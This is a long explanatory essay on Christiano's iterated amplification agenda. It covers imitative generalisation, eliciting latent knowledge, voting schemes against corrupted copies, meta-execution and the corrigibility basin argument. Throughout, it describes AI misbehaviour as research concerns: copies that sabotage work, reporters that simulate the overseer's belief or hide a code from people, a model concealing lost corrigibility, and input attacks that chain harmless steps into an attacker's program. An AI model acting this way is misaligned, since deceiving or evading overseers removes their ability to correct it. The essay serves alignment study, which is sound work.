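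People can easily divide up the work of checking an answer. Ramanujan solved a puzzle about a street of n houses, numbered from 1, where the house numbers on either side of house x have the same sum. The solution is n = 288 and x = 204, and it can be checked by adding up the numbers on each side, which total 20,706. Mathematicians have since proved nearly all of Ramanujan's claims, but Zhu knows of nobody since who has reasoned in his style, and sees no reason why people who break their thinking into explicit steps should be able to reproduce his intuition. Yet if HCH is universal, it should dominate an AI theorem-prover that has Ramanujan's intuition.

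One reader replied that HCH could take the theorem-prover apart, work out why it succeeds and reason in the same way. The same reader pointed out that this might take vastly more effort than running the prover, whereas Christiano wants an overseer only slightly more powerful than the system it oversees. Another reader proposed that HCH could reject any computation that it can't understand within a fixed multiple of the computation's own running time. This would be safer, but it might well rule out M.

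Mathematics is a favourable case for HCH, because other people can look for a proof once someone has stated a result. The only support for M's opinion about a patient is M's good record on earlier patients.

### Facts that nobody can check

In 2020 Christiano described the problem in terms of accessible and inaccessible information. Information is accessible if people can check it directly, or if a model trained on things they can check would also output it correctly. Whether a patient falls ill within five years is accessible, because doctors can wait and see. It is much harder to check whether a treated patient would have stayed healthy without the treatment. A clinical trial can measure the average effect, but nobody can observe the same person both with and without treatment. M might compute a good estimate of the answer because it helps to predict other things, but M won't necessarily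 output that estimate when asked.

Christiano expected such information to matter for competition as well as for individual decisions. He imagined a company that makes every decision by testing its effect on easily measured quantities. It would use up everything it couldn't measure, such as its customers' goodwill and the quality of its code. People who can supervise AI only through measurable proxies might lose to AI systems that act on everything the systems know. People also need access to one particular quantity, how well things are really going, to aim for a good future, while a dangerous AI can pursue any accessible goal that gaining influence would help it achieve.

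He concluded that amplification and debate were unlikely to be a full solution on their own, because they would eventually need knowledge that no tree of questions produces. He still considered IDA the best concrete strategy to scale up, and did not think any other approach did better on this problem.

### Imitative generalisation

About a month later Christiano was more hopeful, because he had a proposal for giving the overseer what a model learns from data. Beth Barnes, who worked on it with him at OpenAI, explained a simplified version in 2021 and called it imitative generalisation. Instead of fitting a network to the data, developers search for a body of knowledge, z, that people can read and use. In the scan example it would work like this:

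1. People judge how plausible z is before seeing the data. This gives prior(z).
2. People assume that z is true and say how likely each recorded outcome is, given the scan. This gives P(y | x, z) for scan x and outcome y.
3. Models learn to predict both kinds of judgment, so that a computer can try many versions of z. It looks for the z that maximises log prior(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z), where the sum runs over all the scans in the data.
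4. People use the winning z to make predictions for a sample of new scans, and a final model learns to imitate them.

Nobody has to study more than one scan at a time. The final model also learns from the same kind of scans it will see in use. People, rather than the network, decide how to apply what was learned from the old data to new cases.

#### An example with small numbers

Suppose all the training scans come from hospitals that share a specialist clinic. The clinic stamps its scans in one corner, and most of its patients go on to develop the disease. The table compares three candidates for z, using natural logarithms. The third column shows the probability that people assign to the correct outcome of each scan when they assume z.

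| z | Prior | Probability per scan | Score, 20 scans | Score, 100 scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The texture predicts the disease | 1 in 100 | 90% | −6.7 | −15.1 |
| The stamp predicts the disease at every hospital | 1 in 10,000 | 95% | −10.2 | −14.3 |
| The texture predicts the disease, and the stamp is informative only at these hospitals | 1 in 1,000 | 95% | −7.9 | −12.0 |

Ordinary training selects a network by how well it fits the data and by any biases that arise from its design and training. The last two candidates fit equally well, so training may favour the stamp rule because the stamp is easy to detect. A network that learned this rule would predict disease for everyone at another hospital that stamps every scan. Imitative generalisation rejects the rule because people find it absurd.

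Even with a sensible prior, the method gives a good answer only if the search also finds the third candidate. With 100 scans, the stamp rule beats the plain texture rule because it fits better.

#### A body of knowledge too large to read

The knowledge in ten million scans would not fit in a sentence, and Christiano considered texts trillions of words long. He suggested that a further model could produce any part of z on request, with z organised so that people could break each part into slightly simpler ones. People would then use amplification, judging and using z with AI help, perhaps through a debate in which each side quotes the few passages that matter. According to Barnes, debate alone could answer the same questions only if it could include a search of the entire training set wherever one was needed.

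It may be impossible to put visual skill into words, so Barnes considered making z a neural network with notes on what its parts detect. But the notes could be wrong. If someone labelled the stamp detector "lung texture", the network would fit the data just as well, and people would have to notice that the structure didn't match the label. Searching for weights and accurate notes together may also be much harder than training the network alone.

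#### A persuasive but false body of knowledge

People can be wrong about how plausible z is. If a well-written passage made them rate the stamp rule at 1 in 50 instead of 1 in 10,000, the rule's score on 100 scans would rise from −14.3 to −9.0, making it the highest. A search for high scores will tend to find such passages if they exist, much as training for approval finds persuasive answers.

One critic added that people are bad at judging even simple claims in advance, and that nobody knows how to rate thousands of claims that affect one another. Defenders replied that people only need to say whether a change makes z more or less plausible, and that they can use amplification to help them decide. That reply holds only if amplified people can recognise false but appealing theories, which is part of what the method was supposed to make easier.

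### Eliciting latent knowledge

Imitative generalisation has to find knowledge in a form that people can use, so gradient descent without that restriction may find better predictors for the same effort. The alternative is to let M learn in whatever way works best and then get it to report what it knows. This became the main research problem at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Christiano was working by December 2021.

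In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) consider a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show. A planning program chooses actions whose predicted results look good, and some of those actions work by tampering with the cameras. In the scan example, M would predict each patient's future scans under different treatments. Suppose one drug leaves a residue that hides the texture while the disease gets worse. M predicts clean scans because its internal model includes the residue, so the program chooses that drug.

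The developers want to train a second component, the reporter, to read M's internal state and answer questions such as "will the lungs be healthy?" They can train it only on cases where doctors know the answer. Two very different reporters would do equally well:

- A direct translator puts what M knows into words. It says that the lungs will not be healthy.
- A human simulator works out what a doctor would conclude from the scans. It says that they will be.

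Training may favour the human simulator because M already knows a lot about how people think, while a direct translator needs new machinery to turn M's internal state into language. One reader doubted that this difference was large. An honest reporter also has to decide which true statements to make and how much detail the listener wants. The announcement of the work, *ARC's first technical report*, describes the core difficulty as learning how to map an AI's model of the world to a human's.

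Amplification doesn't automatically solve this, because the reporter can simulate H together with any AI helpers H has. ARC's human simulator already represents the limit of a process in which AI helps people train another AI, which helps them train the next. The simulator gives the right answer if the amplified doctor would discover the residue, and otherwise repeats the doctor's mistake. Simulating such a long process might be too slow to be worthwhile, or the process might always reach the truth, but either claim would have to be shown.

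#### The 2022 prize

In January and February 2022, ARC offered prizes for training methods that would favour the direct translator. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals, 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions, for a total of $274,000. A proposal could win by surviving the counterexamples that ARC had already listed. ARC then described a new counterexample for each of the main winning approaches, including these five:

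| Proposal | Why it might favour honesty | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that help a second AI with some task | True answers contain useful information about M's state | The reporter hides a code in details that people can't check |
| Require similar answers when M's state changes only slightly | A human simulator changes its answer abruptly when tampering becomes too quick to see | M may store facts as sentences, where adding "not" is a small change |
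| Penalise reading many parts of M's state | The truth may depend on different parts from what people will believe | Predicting people's beliefs sometimes takes fewer parts |
| Compress M's state before the reporter reads it | Compression might remove what a human simulator needs | The compression can itself use a human simulator |
| Train reporters for a series of gradually stronger models | Staying honest needs only a small change each time | A model may begin to predict in a new way, for which simulating a human is easier |

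The last proposal is closest to IDA because it tries to preserve honesty through many small steps. ARC objects that small improvements in prediction can require a large change in how a truthful reporter works.

These counterexamples are imagined worst cases, not experiments. Some need strong assumptions. For example, ARC wasn't sure that anyone could compute the compression in the fourth row. The contest showed that none of these ideas is guaranteed to work, but several might still work on ordinary models.

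### From questions to the inside of the network

After the contest, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) began looking for the reasons behind correlations in a model's output. In the scan example, predicted scans usually look clean because the lungs are healthy. If the scans for a new drug look clean for a different reason, developers could reject the drug without understanding what it does. This approach, called mechanistic anomaly detection, requires less of H than universality does, but it needs a formal definition of an explanation and a practical way to find one. ARC considers this a relatively modest goal for interpretability, the study of the internal workings of networks, and says that failure would be a serious obstacle for the whole field.

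Other researchers have tried to elicit language models' knowledge without human labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports that its method, internal coherence maximization, matched or exceeded training with human supervision on various tasks, including training a general-purpose assistant. The method searches for true-or-false labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. The results are good evidence that models often contain more knowledge than their human labellers can teach them.

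Unsupervised elicitation doesn't rule out the human simulator. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) warns that a dataset may contain a feature that people can't detect and that stands out to the model more than truth does. "What a doctor would say" could be such a feature, because doctors' opinions, like true statements, are fairly consistent and predictable from one another.

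*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a model under oversight of varying quality, tells it how good the oversight is, and at deployment asks it to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. ARC considered a similar idea in 2022 and objected that a model can learn how answers vary across the evaluators it has seen without learning to answer truthfully for one that never existed. The model's idea of an ideal doctor might miss the same knowledge that the best real doctor misses.

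Interpretability researchers can test their tools by trying to recover answers that people already know from models that don't output them. *MechELK* (2026) uses 1,200 factual questions and models trained to answer them incorrectly while retaining the correct answers, along with 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common falsehoods. Known answers let researchers measure accuracy, but also make the test easier than the original problem, in which the model has information about the residue that no doctor has.

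## How errors and attacks accumulate over rounds

Amplification relies on many copies of a model, and any of them might go wrong, so even an overseer who knows everything relevant can still fail. In October 2016 Christiano described two versions of this problem. In one, a copy occasionally fails by chance, whatever question it receives, and he called the fix reliability amplification. The other, which he proposed to fix with security amplification, occurs when a particular input makes every copy fail.

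Failure here includes unintentional mistakes, but Christiano was mainly worried about a copy that stops being corrigible and sabotages the work. He therefore assumed that one such copy could ruin the whole result.

### A small failure rate grows quickly

Suppose the model behaves like a well-meaning agent with probability 1 − ε and like an adversary with probability ε. If an answer combines ten calls to the model, and one bad call is enough to spoil it, the answer is bad with probability

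1 − (1 − ε)¹⁰

If an amplified system calls its model ten times and fails whenever any call fails, an independent 1% chance of failure per call gives the system a 9.6% failure rate. A new model that perfectly imitates the system also copies its failures, so the second round starts at 9.6% and ends at 63%. A much lower starting rate only delays the problem, since a first model that fails once in a billion calls still leads to a 63% failure rate after nine rounds.

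### Three agents and a vote

Engineers protect computers from random faults by running a calculation three times and taking the majority result. Christiano adapted this to agents whose answers can differ and still be good:

1. Sample three agents from the model.
2. Let them talk for a while, then have each propose an action.
3. Have each agent mark the proposals it approves of.
4. Take the proposal with the most approvals, choosing at random if there is a tie.

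If all three agents are good, the result is good. If two or three are bad, the vote cannot correct the result, but with ε = 1% this happens only 0.03% of the time. In the best case, where two good agents always defeat a single bad one, the vote reduces the failure rate from 1% to 0.03%. An answer that combines ten of these votes fails about 0.3% of the time, so the system is both more capable and more reliable. Even in the best case, the model has to start with a failure rate below about 3.5%, or ten calls add more failures than the votes remove.

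Groups with exactly one bad agent are about a hundred times as common as groups with two or three. Let a be the probability that such a group chooses the bad agent's proposal. The failure rate after a vote is then

3ε(1 − ε)²a + 3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³

If the good agents can't tell the proposals apart, a is 1/3 and the vote doesn't lower the failure rate. To offset the risk added by combining ten calls, the vote has to cut the failure rate from 1% to 0.1%, which requires a to be below about 2.4%. The table shows how the failure rate changes if every round combines ten calls and distillation is perfect.

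| Round | No vote | Vote, a = 0 | Vote, a = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 9.6% | 0.3% | 3.2% |
| 2 | 63% | 0.03% | 11% |
| 3 | 99.996% | 0.0002% | 47% |

In the last case, voting twice can just barely keep the system as reliable as it was. If three groups of three agents each produce a proposal and the groups then vote, the failure rate per call falls to just under 0.1%, assuming a stays at 10%. Each of the ten calls then takes nine agents.

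### What the good agents have to manage

The good agents must be able to recognise each other's answers as good. If they can't, the bad answer doesn't stand out and voting can't make it less likely, as in Sunkaraneni and colleagues' example of many good actions and one bad one.

Agreement is harder over a series of decisions. For example, three architects might each have a complete plan for a house in mind. They can vote on where to lay the foundations, but this commits the group to one architect's plan. If that architect later turns out to be bad, the other two can't take over because they don't know the rest of the plan. Christiano's solution is for the agents to develop a shared plan that any of them could continue. It would also be enough for every pair to develop such a plan, if the third agent could settle their later disputes.

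The agents must also have similar abilities. With ε = 1%, about 3% of groups contain at least one bad agent. Even if the good agents reject its proposal, it can influence which of theirs wins. Agents of equal ability can offset this by favouring the better proposal, but a much more intelligent adversary could steer them towards one with a flaw they can't see. Christiano thought no scheme was likely to work if an agent was a malicious superintelligence with probability ε and a friendly human otherwise.

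### Paying for reliability with ability

Voting also takes time, and any time agents spend arguing about proposals is time they can't spend solving the problem. Each vote therefore makes the system more reliable but less capable, while each round of splitting has the opposite effect.

Let Δ′ be the ability gained from a round of splitting and R′ the factor by which it multiplies the failure rate. Let Δ be the ability lost in a vote and R the factor by which it divides the failure rate. Christiano's condition for progress is

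Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R

In words, splitting must add more ability per unit of reliability lost than voting removes per unit of reliability restored. The condition uses logarithms because failure rates multiply from step to step. For example, if splitting multiplies the failure rate by 10 and each vote divides it by 3.3, about two votes cancel one round of splitting, so that round must add more ability than two votes remove.

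The best case is much easier because a vote reduces the failure rate ε to about 3ε², which helps more as failures become rarer. A fixed number of rounds recovers the ability lost in a vote and multiplies the failure rate by a fixed amount. If ε is small enough, the vote more than compensates for that increase. Christiano expected real agents to do worse and achieve only a roughly constant reduction. He considered his condition quite plausible but far from certain.

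Voting also can't make the system more reliable than the human and the training process allow. In the ten-call example, the failure rate keeps rising even with best-case votes if each distillation adds new failures at a rate above about 0.8%.

### Why ratings are less fragile

Errors accumulate differently in approval-based amplification, because the next model learns from ratings instead of copying answers. Suppose the overseer normally rates a good answer 0.9 and a harmful one 0.1, but in 9.6% of cases a bad helper corrupts the ratings, so the good answer gets 0 and the harmful one gets 1. The average ratings are then 0.81 and 0.19. A model that learns to maximise its average rating will still always give the good answer, so the next round doesn't inherit the 9.6% failure rate. The harmful answer would get the higher average rating only if bad helpers corrupted the ratings in more than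 44% of cases.

Christiano described this as built-in reliability amplification. If the overseer fails 1% of the time, the reward changes by only about 0.01, which shouldn't make a highly undesirable action look attractive. It could change the order of two answers with almost equal ratings, but that does little harm. Real reinforcement learning is imperfect, so the model may still fail occasionally, and a later round could amplify those failures.

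Training on the overseer's approval makes random overseer errors less dangerous, but this protection depends on errors being rare for every possible answer. If one harmful answer fools the overseer every time, its average rating is high and training will tend to find it, so predictable errors become more dangerous.

### Copies fail on the same problems

The voting calculations assume that agents fail independently. One reader questioned where independent failures would come from, since it seems more natural for an agent to go wrong because of something in the input. If so, the other copies are likely to go wrong too.

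Sunkaraneni and colleagues' software repair experiment shows how strongly copies' errors can be correlated. A single attempt by GPT-5.4 nano failed on 33% of 500 tasks, and all eight attempts failed on 21%, or 105 tasks. Those tasks accounted for nearly two-thirds of all failed attempts. If the attempts had failed independently, all eight would have failed on only about 0.014% of tasks, or less than one task. These were failures of ability rather than intent, and sabotage might follow a different pattern, but they give little reason to assume that copies fail independently.

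Different models can share errors too. In Shi and colleagues' study, the correlation between Sonnet's errors and Gemini's was 0.60. If two agents each failed 1% of the time with the same correlation, they would fail together about 0.6% of the time, 60 times as often as if their failures were independent. This is only an illustration, because the models in the study made errors much more than 1% of the time, and the correlation might be different for rare failures.

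A small overlap in agents' failures can undo the benefit of voting. Suppose each of three agents fails 1% of the time, and some of these failures affect all three at once while the rest are independent. Even if the other two agents always outvote a single failing one, a system that relies on ten votes is less reliable than a single call once more than about 7.5% of each agent's failures are shared.

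Errors in long tasks can also grow faster than independent mistakes would predict. If independent mistakes in each room had been the only problem in Shin and colleagues' maze experiment, the better model would have solved about 96% of the longer mazes, but it solved 80.9%. The weaker model would have solved about 25%, but it solved 19.4%. Some of the extra failures may come from training on labels that contained mistakes, which is how errors would build up in IDA. Longer mazes may also be harder for other reasons.

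Letting unreliable agents abstain might improve a vote. Under the Condorcet jury theorem, the majority of a large enough group is almost certain to be right if members vote independently and each is right more than half the time. *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination* (Karge, 2026) extends this guarantee to agents that first learn how reliable they are and then vote only if they are confident enough. But each agent in this model has a fixed level of competence, so the extended guarantee doesn't cover an agent that is reliable on almost everything and confidently wrong about one question.

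When each copy is more likely to fail than succeed on a question, adding votes makes the result worse, as it does with a judge that prefers bad answers. If each of three copies independently fails 90% of the time, their majority fails 97% of the time.

### Inputs that defeat every copy

In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano defines an attack as a sequence of messages that makes an agent stop behaving cooperatively. For instance, a clever argument might persuade a person to sabotage a project. Using ten copies of that person would not help, because the same argument would persuade them all. The attack could come from outside or arise by chance during the work.

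Security amplification tries to build a group that is harder to attack than any of its members, measured by how hard it is to find an input that works as an attack. If each round makes the search several times harder, attacks may eventually become so difficult to find that nobody encounters one. This would remove weaknesses the model inherited from people, but not those created by training.

Christiano's proposal was a procedure called meta-execution, in which no agent sees the whole input. A message consists of some text and pointers to other messages or agents. An agent might receive the question "What is the smallest number in [list]?", where [list] is a pointer. It can do four things:

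- open a pointer and look at another small part of the material
- create a new agent
- send a question to an agent, with pointers to any material the agent needs
- reply, which ends its own task

To produce an output, the system asks the agents what should happen next and translates their reply into an action, if necessary through a series of yes-or-no questions. Each agent has a limited budget of operations and must give up some of it when it asks for help. Nobody can alter an existing message. An agent that sorts a list, for example, creates a new list, so agents don't need to track who else is using the old one.

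#### A magic phrase

Suppose the agent fails whenever it reads or even thinks of the phrase "not playing solitaire". The designers can't list every weakness in advance, so the defence has to work even if no one knows about the phrase.

When meta-execution processes a sentence containing the phrase, one agent sees only that there is a sentence with a list of words, and separate agents each look at one word. Other agents combine the results into a structure that means, roughly, that person [x] is not doing activity [y]. The system can then work with the meaning of the sentence even though no agent has seen the phrase's three words together.

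An agent could still produce the phrase while writing its own message. Christiano suggests that agents vary their wording at random, so that an attacker can't easily make them produce a particular unusual phrase. The attacker then has to create a situation in which the group is likely to say the phrase anyway, which should be much harder than sending it. Voting can handle the rare cases where the phrase appears by accident. None of this would help if the phrase were as common as "one more", but an agent with that weakness would be too insecure to start with.

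Reading every message word by word would be extremely slow, but with repeated rounds, agents can split a long message into sentences and pass each one to a distilled model that has already learned to handle sentences safely.

#### An unreasonably compelling argument

A false argument that convinces everyone is harder to handle, because somebody has to judge it. Breaking it into words doesn't help if the flaw is in the reasoning.

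With meta-execution, agents would judge an argument more abstractly. They would ask whether conclusion [x] follows from premises [a] and [b], with other agents looking into each part, rather than read the argument and decide whether it feels right. They could then examine a record of the steps that led them to accept it. Christiano counts an argument as unreasonably compelling if people who fully understood how they had evaluated it would not think they should have been persuaded.

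An attacker might find an argument that passes this test too. People would find the argument convincing, then the record of their evaluation, then the record of their evaluation of that record. If such an argument exists, it limits security amplification, because further rounds can never make the system harder to attack than the argument is to find. Christiano struggled to think of a plausible example and wasn't sure that an argument with so much support should count as an attack. He thought it much more likely that people would be unable to evaluate arguments in this abstract way at all.

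### Why smaller questions might be safer

*Universality and security amplification* tries to make the underlying idea more precise. It measures the complexity of a question Q as

k(Q) = −log₂ μ(Q)

where μ(Q) is the probability that a well-meaning person who picks questions at random, using any of a wide range of methods, would pick Q. A question that turns up once in 10⁸ tries has a complexity of about 27 bits.

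Half the time, the person thinks of a larger question and picks one of its subquestions. If each question has N subquestions, then for a subquestion Q′

μ(Q′) > Σ μ(Qᵢ) / 2N

where the sum covers every question Qᵢ that could lead to Q′. For example, "When did this event happen?" could be part of asking whether the event helped cause the Great Depression or whether it was a result of the Spanish flu. The subquestion is simpler than the question it came from if that question accounts for no more than 1/2N of the sum. With 16 subquestions, this is one part in 32, so each subquestion has to leave out about five bits of information about its source.

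Suppose the simplest attack on a person has complexity kᴬ. If the group can break every question at least that complex into pieces below kᴬ, nobody in it sees an attack. The simplest attack on the whole group must then be more complex than kᴬ, and further rounds can raise that minimum further. Christiano was sure his definition of complexity was not the right one, but hoped a better one would support the same argument.

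The argument also requires the simplest questions to be safe, which people could test. Ten people each writing a question every 30 seconds would produce about two million a year. Christiano guessed that if they deliberately looked for attacks, they would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would. He therefore estimated that a set of 10⁸ inputs is probably safe.

### Why meta-execution is not enough

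Christiano later added a note to his 2016 proposal saying that he still found the basic approach plausible, but that it was now clear meta-execution could not work on its own. He did not give reasons in the note, but the most likely ones are two difficulties he discusses in *Universality and security amplification*.

Some abilities, such as translation, are lost when tasks are split into smaller ones. After enough rounds, the system may retain no knowledge of French and be able only to suggest consulting a dictionary. Christiano accepts this loss. His overseer would answer only the billion or so most common questions, and he hopes that enough of these limited overseers could still reach any level of general ability.

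The system could recover some of the missing knowledge from outside sources, such as a human translator. It would then have to decide how far to trust the translator, who might have been deceived or corrupted. Christiano thinks this at least separates the problem from training.

It may be possible to break down some abilities that seem indivisible. In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Saunders quotes Christiano's account of an informal game in which two debaters argue about what a picture shows. One debater might say that it shows a cat because it has pointed ears, then defend this by saying that two lines meet at 60 degrees. If they still disagree, the judge can look at a single pixel. After three games, Christiano believed that the honest player could win quite easily and that amplification could therefore classify images without anyone seeing a whole one. Three games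 are very little evidence, and a sense of what a French sentence means has nothing as definite as a pixel for a judge to check.

The other difficulty is that a group of cooperative agents can behave badly even if nobody has attacked any of them. This could happen if they optimise for a rough model of the user's values, as in Saunders's example. A critic described another way, based on a hacking method called return-oriented programming. A hacker who can't insert new code into a program can sometimes string together fragments of its existing code to do something its designers never intended. An attacker's input to meta-execution might similarly get agents to carry out steps that are each harmless but together run a program the attacker chose. Christiano awarded this criticism $3,000 in a contest for objections to his approach.

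Saunders added that small inputs might make such an attack harder to notice, because no agent sees enough to recognise it. As with obfuscated arguments, each piece may look fine to the agent checking it. Limiting what agents see can therefore protect each agent but make the group less secure.

Christiano thought people could test many of these ideas by acting as the agents themselves. He spent part of a summer experimenting with meta-execution for programming and became more optimistic. But he expected it to be hard to tell whether the procedure had improved security, since failing to find an attack doesn't show that none exists.

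The alternative is to let overseers read more and secure the system by other means. According to Saunders, Christiano thought that training the distilled model to behave acceptably even in the worst case might make it secure despite an insecure overseer. Saunders also suggests using high-bandwidth IDA only for limited tasks and for a limited time, while researchers work on a method that can scale further. This would limit the number of copies and rounds, which would reduce the chance that a single corrupted copy corrupts the others.

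## The argument that alignment carries over from round to round

Voting and restricted inputs can limit the damage from a few bad copies, but only if the other copies are good. The reason to expect good copies in every round is an argument by induction, which rests on Cotra's conditions for preserving alignment:

1. The first model, M[0], is aligned, because it learned by narrow training from an aligned human, H.
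2. If M[n] is aligned, so is Amp(M[n]), the group in which H works with copies of M[n].
3. If Amp(M[n]) is aligned, so is M[n+1], the model that learns from the group's answers or ratings.
4. Therefore every later model is aligned.

The argument is valid, so the dispute is about its premises and the meaning of "aligned". The argument is appealing partly because every step is small. Christiano stresses that the smartest aligned system available is never much less intelligent than the one in training, so nobody has to instil good intentions in a vastly superior intelligence all at once.

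### What has to carry over

An assistant's good behaviour doesn't guarantee that its successor will behave well. Stuart Armstrong, who had already criticised IDA in *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, pointed out to Christiano that if an assistant M[n] is "nice" only because it lacks some power or hasn't thought of some plan, its niceness is no evidence that its successor M[n+1] will be nice. For example, an assistant that has never embezzled money may have had no access to the accounts, and its successor might have access.

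Christiano confirmed that he meant an aligned agent not only takes no unaligned actions, but also judges a more capable agent's decisions in a way that preserves alignment, including the disposition to keep preserving it. Armstrong agreed that this stronger property carries over from round to round, but found it much less intuitive. H has to ensure that M[0] is good, that M[0] will approve only good successors, that those successors will do the same, and so on.

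He expected any precise version of the property to do one of four things:

- It fails to carry over.
- It carries over because it already contains everything people value, so the induction achieves nothing.
- It carries over but is too narrow to guarantee a good outcome.
- It carries over and gives a good outcome, but needs only one or two rounds.

Armstrong considered the last of these the least likely. To show how a narrow property can fail, one reader described an AI that is aligned except that it doesn't care how much energy it uses. If it starts at one watt and uses ten times as much after every round, nobody has reason to object for several rounds, but after ten rounds it uses ten gigawatts.

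Another reader replied that the list fits agents that maximise some simple measure of value, but early IDA models need not be like that. A model might want to help people, recognise that it doesn't yet know how, and ask them. That attitude could last through many rounds before any model worked out what people value, and the induction would have mattered in each of those rounds.

A different critic asked why IDA needs rounds at all. If M[1] must already have the crucial property, the critic argued, developers could train a powerful system to have it directly. Christiano agreed that they should if they knew how to do so without a more capable overseer, which amplification is meant to supply.

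### Why corrigibility and not correct values

Christiano's *Corrigibility* (2017) explains why he hoped to pass on corrigibility. An agent generally prefers successors that share its own preferences. If it has learned a slightly distorted version of human values, it will try to pass on the distortion, and later agents may add distortions of their own. A corrigible agent instead prefers successors that share the overseer's preferences. Even if it knows those preferences only roughly, it knows that the overseer would want the approximation to improve.

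Early models may also be unable to learn human values. In low-bandwidth IDA, where each overseer sees only a few words, M[1] cannot learn what H cares about in life. It might still learn to ask, report and defer. A much later model could then work out what a particular user values, and its corrigibility would make it use that knowledge to help.

Christiano distinguishes two reasons an agent might let people switch it off. One agent allows the shutdown because it serves the long-term goals the agent shares with its overseer. A small disagreement about those goals can turn this agent into an adversary. The other agent acts on what its overseer wants now, and switches off because the overseer wants it to. It only needs to be able to predict that people object to being deceived or locked out, which doesn't require an accurate theory of human values. Christiano thinks this prediction is easy compared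 with devising a clever deception, and that smarter agents will find it easier still.

### The broad basin

Christiano concludes that corrigibility is a broad "basin of attraction". An agent that is roughly corrigible helps people find and fix its remaining flaws, so its successors become more corrigible. He compares this to walking along the bottom of a ravine rather than along a balance beam, because small missteps lead back to the path.

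A simple model shows why this would help the induction. Let d[n] be the distance between M[n]'s disposition and the intended one. Suppose each round leaves a fraction c of the old error and adds a new error e:

d[n+1] = c · d[n] + e

Suppose e is 1. If nobody corrects anything, c is 1 and the error reaches 50 after 50 rounds. If the model and its overseer remove a fifth of the old error every round, c is 0.8 and the error never exceeds 5. If each model instead makes its inherited flaws 10% worse, c is 1.1 and the error passes 1,000 within 50 rounds. Christiano claims, in effect, that c is below 1 for every agent in a basin around the intended disposition, and that the errors settle well within that basin. Premises 2 and 3 then only have to hold well enough that no round moves the model out of it.

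He doesn't claim to have proved this. He calls his account "not at all formal" and accepts that some small changes to a mind would make it stop being corrigible. He also grants that corrigibility learned from examples can fail in unfamiliar situations, so it can't be the only protection against such failures.

Some errors can also damage the means of correcting them. One commenter compares a corrigible AI to a space probe that engineers can reach only by radio. They can fix almost anything by uploading new software, except an upload that stops the probe from accepting more. An error in corrigibility itself is like that faulty upload. Wei Dai made a similar point about persuasion. Christiano had said that an AI should influence what its users value only in ways they want, so that they are no worse off than they would be after ordinary reflection. Dai replied that small mistakes about which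 influences they would welcome could snowball. Those mistakes would also change the users who should correct them.

#### Flaws that nobody can see yet

*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* argues that correction will stop working before it reaches the most important flaws. It compares AI developers to engineers who must build a cargo ship that will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, but can test it only on a lake. They will soon fix every leak they can see. After that they can learn nothing more from the tests, and success depends on understanding how an ocean storm differs from conditions on the lake.

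Some of an AI's flaws may appear only after it has helped run many research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about its own motives. It might then discover a desire that had no effect while the AI couldn't satisfy it. It might also have been seeking the approval of an imagined overseer, who becomes easier to fool as the AI gets smarter. Even an honest AI can't report these flaws beforehand, because it doesn't know about them. Once a flaw appears, training against examples of it may only teach the AI to pass the test.

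In the simple model above, this means that part of the new error is not corrected. If a tenth of it remains each round, the uncorrected error reaches 5 units by the fiftieth round and keeps growing.

One possible reply is that IDA proceeds in small steps, so each round only has to handle a slightly unfamiliar situation. The post argues that this kind of gradual approach probably wouldn't help much, because a sufficiently capable model that was no longer corrigible could hide the fact. It concludes that the approach is almost certain to fail. That conclusion depends on an intuitive estimate of how many hidden flaws could survive testing, which nobody has measured. The comparison with a ship also leaves out the disputed question of whether a model would help its developers find its flaws, since a ship can't do that.

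Another critic imagines an AI that grows fond of someone and privately resolves to help its supervisor unless the supervisor tries to hurt that person. The AI is no longer corrigible, although its daily behaviour has not changed. The critic admits that the story is made up and treats the AI like a human, but thinks the same is true of the argument for the basin.

*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes making the basin more dependable by giving an AI no goal except corrigibility. An AI that also wants to cure cancer has a reason to resist shutdown, because it can't cure cancer while switched off. Harms also expects a basin, but rejects Christiano's view that corrigibility will emerge from training a system to satisfy people's immediate preferences. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Harms said that essentially nobody had tested the proposal, with no benchmarks,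 training runs or experimental papers. It is therefore still unknown whether c is below 1 for any real training method.

### Do aligned parts make an aligned whole?

In his 2018 critique of IDA, Yudkowsky disputed the amplification premise. He argued that if good people operate the parts of a computer and nobody knows what it is computing, their goodness has no effect on the result. He called such an organisation a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about a person who follows rules for manipulating Chinese symbols without understanding them.

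Yudkowsky asked Christiano to consider agents who each work for one day. They start out knowing arithmetic and can learn algebra by the evening. Together they have to invent Hessian-free optimisation, a technique for training neural networks that relies on calculus. He couldn't see how they would do it except by blindly carrying out the steps of some larger intelligence. None of them would then understand the invention well enough to tell whether the system was using it for good or evil.

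Christiano replied that he had never assumed that every group of aligned parts is aligned. In his view, misalignment results from particular optimisation pressures. He wanted to start with weak agents that do no harmful optimisation, combine them in a way that adds ability without introducing harmful optimisation, and repeat. He agreed that aligned agents can carry out unaligned optimisation, and that amplification fails if they do. He thought the disagreement was about whether difficult thinking can be divided up, and wanted to settle it with experiments on simple tasks.

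This reply answers the objection by changing the premise. Under the new premise, Amp(M[n]) is aligned if M[n] is aligned *and* the method of combining copies adds no harmful optimisation. Much then depends on the method, as it did when Saunders wanted researchers to write a manual for the people in HCH. The experiments on dividing tasks have mostly measured whether the answers were right, which is only part of what the new premise requires. For example, a group could correctly invent Hessian-free optimisation without anyone in it knowing what the invention was for.

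### Imitation that is not exact

Yudkowsky was more sympathetic to imitation. He thought an exact copy of a good person's behaviour would be as trustworthy as the person and would avoid what he called the "X-and-only-X" problem. Suppose developers reward an AI for writing a program that solves Rubik's cubes. They can easily check that the program solves them, but it is much harder to check that it does nothing else, such as manipulating the computer's memory to send mobile phone signals. An exact imitation of an honest programmer would write a program without such extra behaviour.

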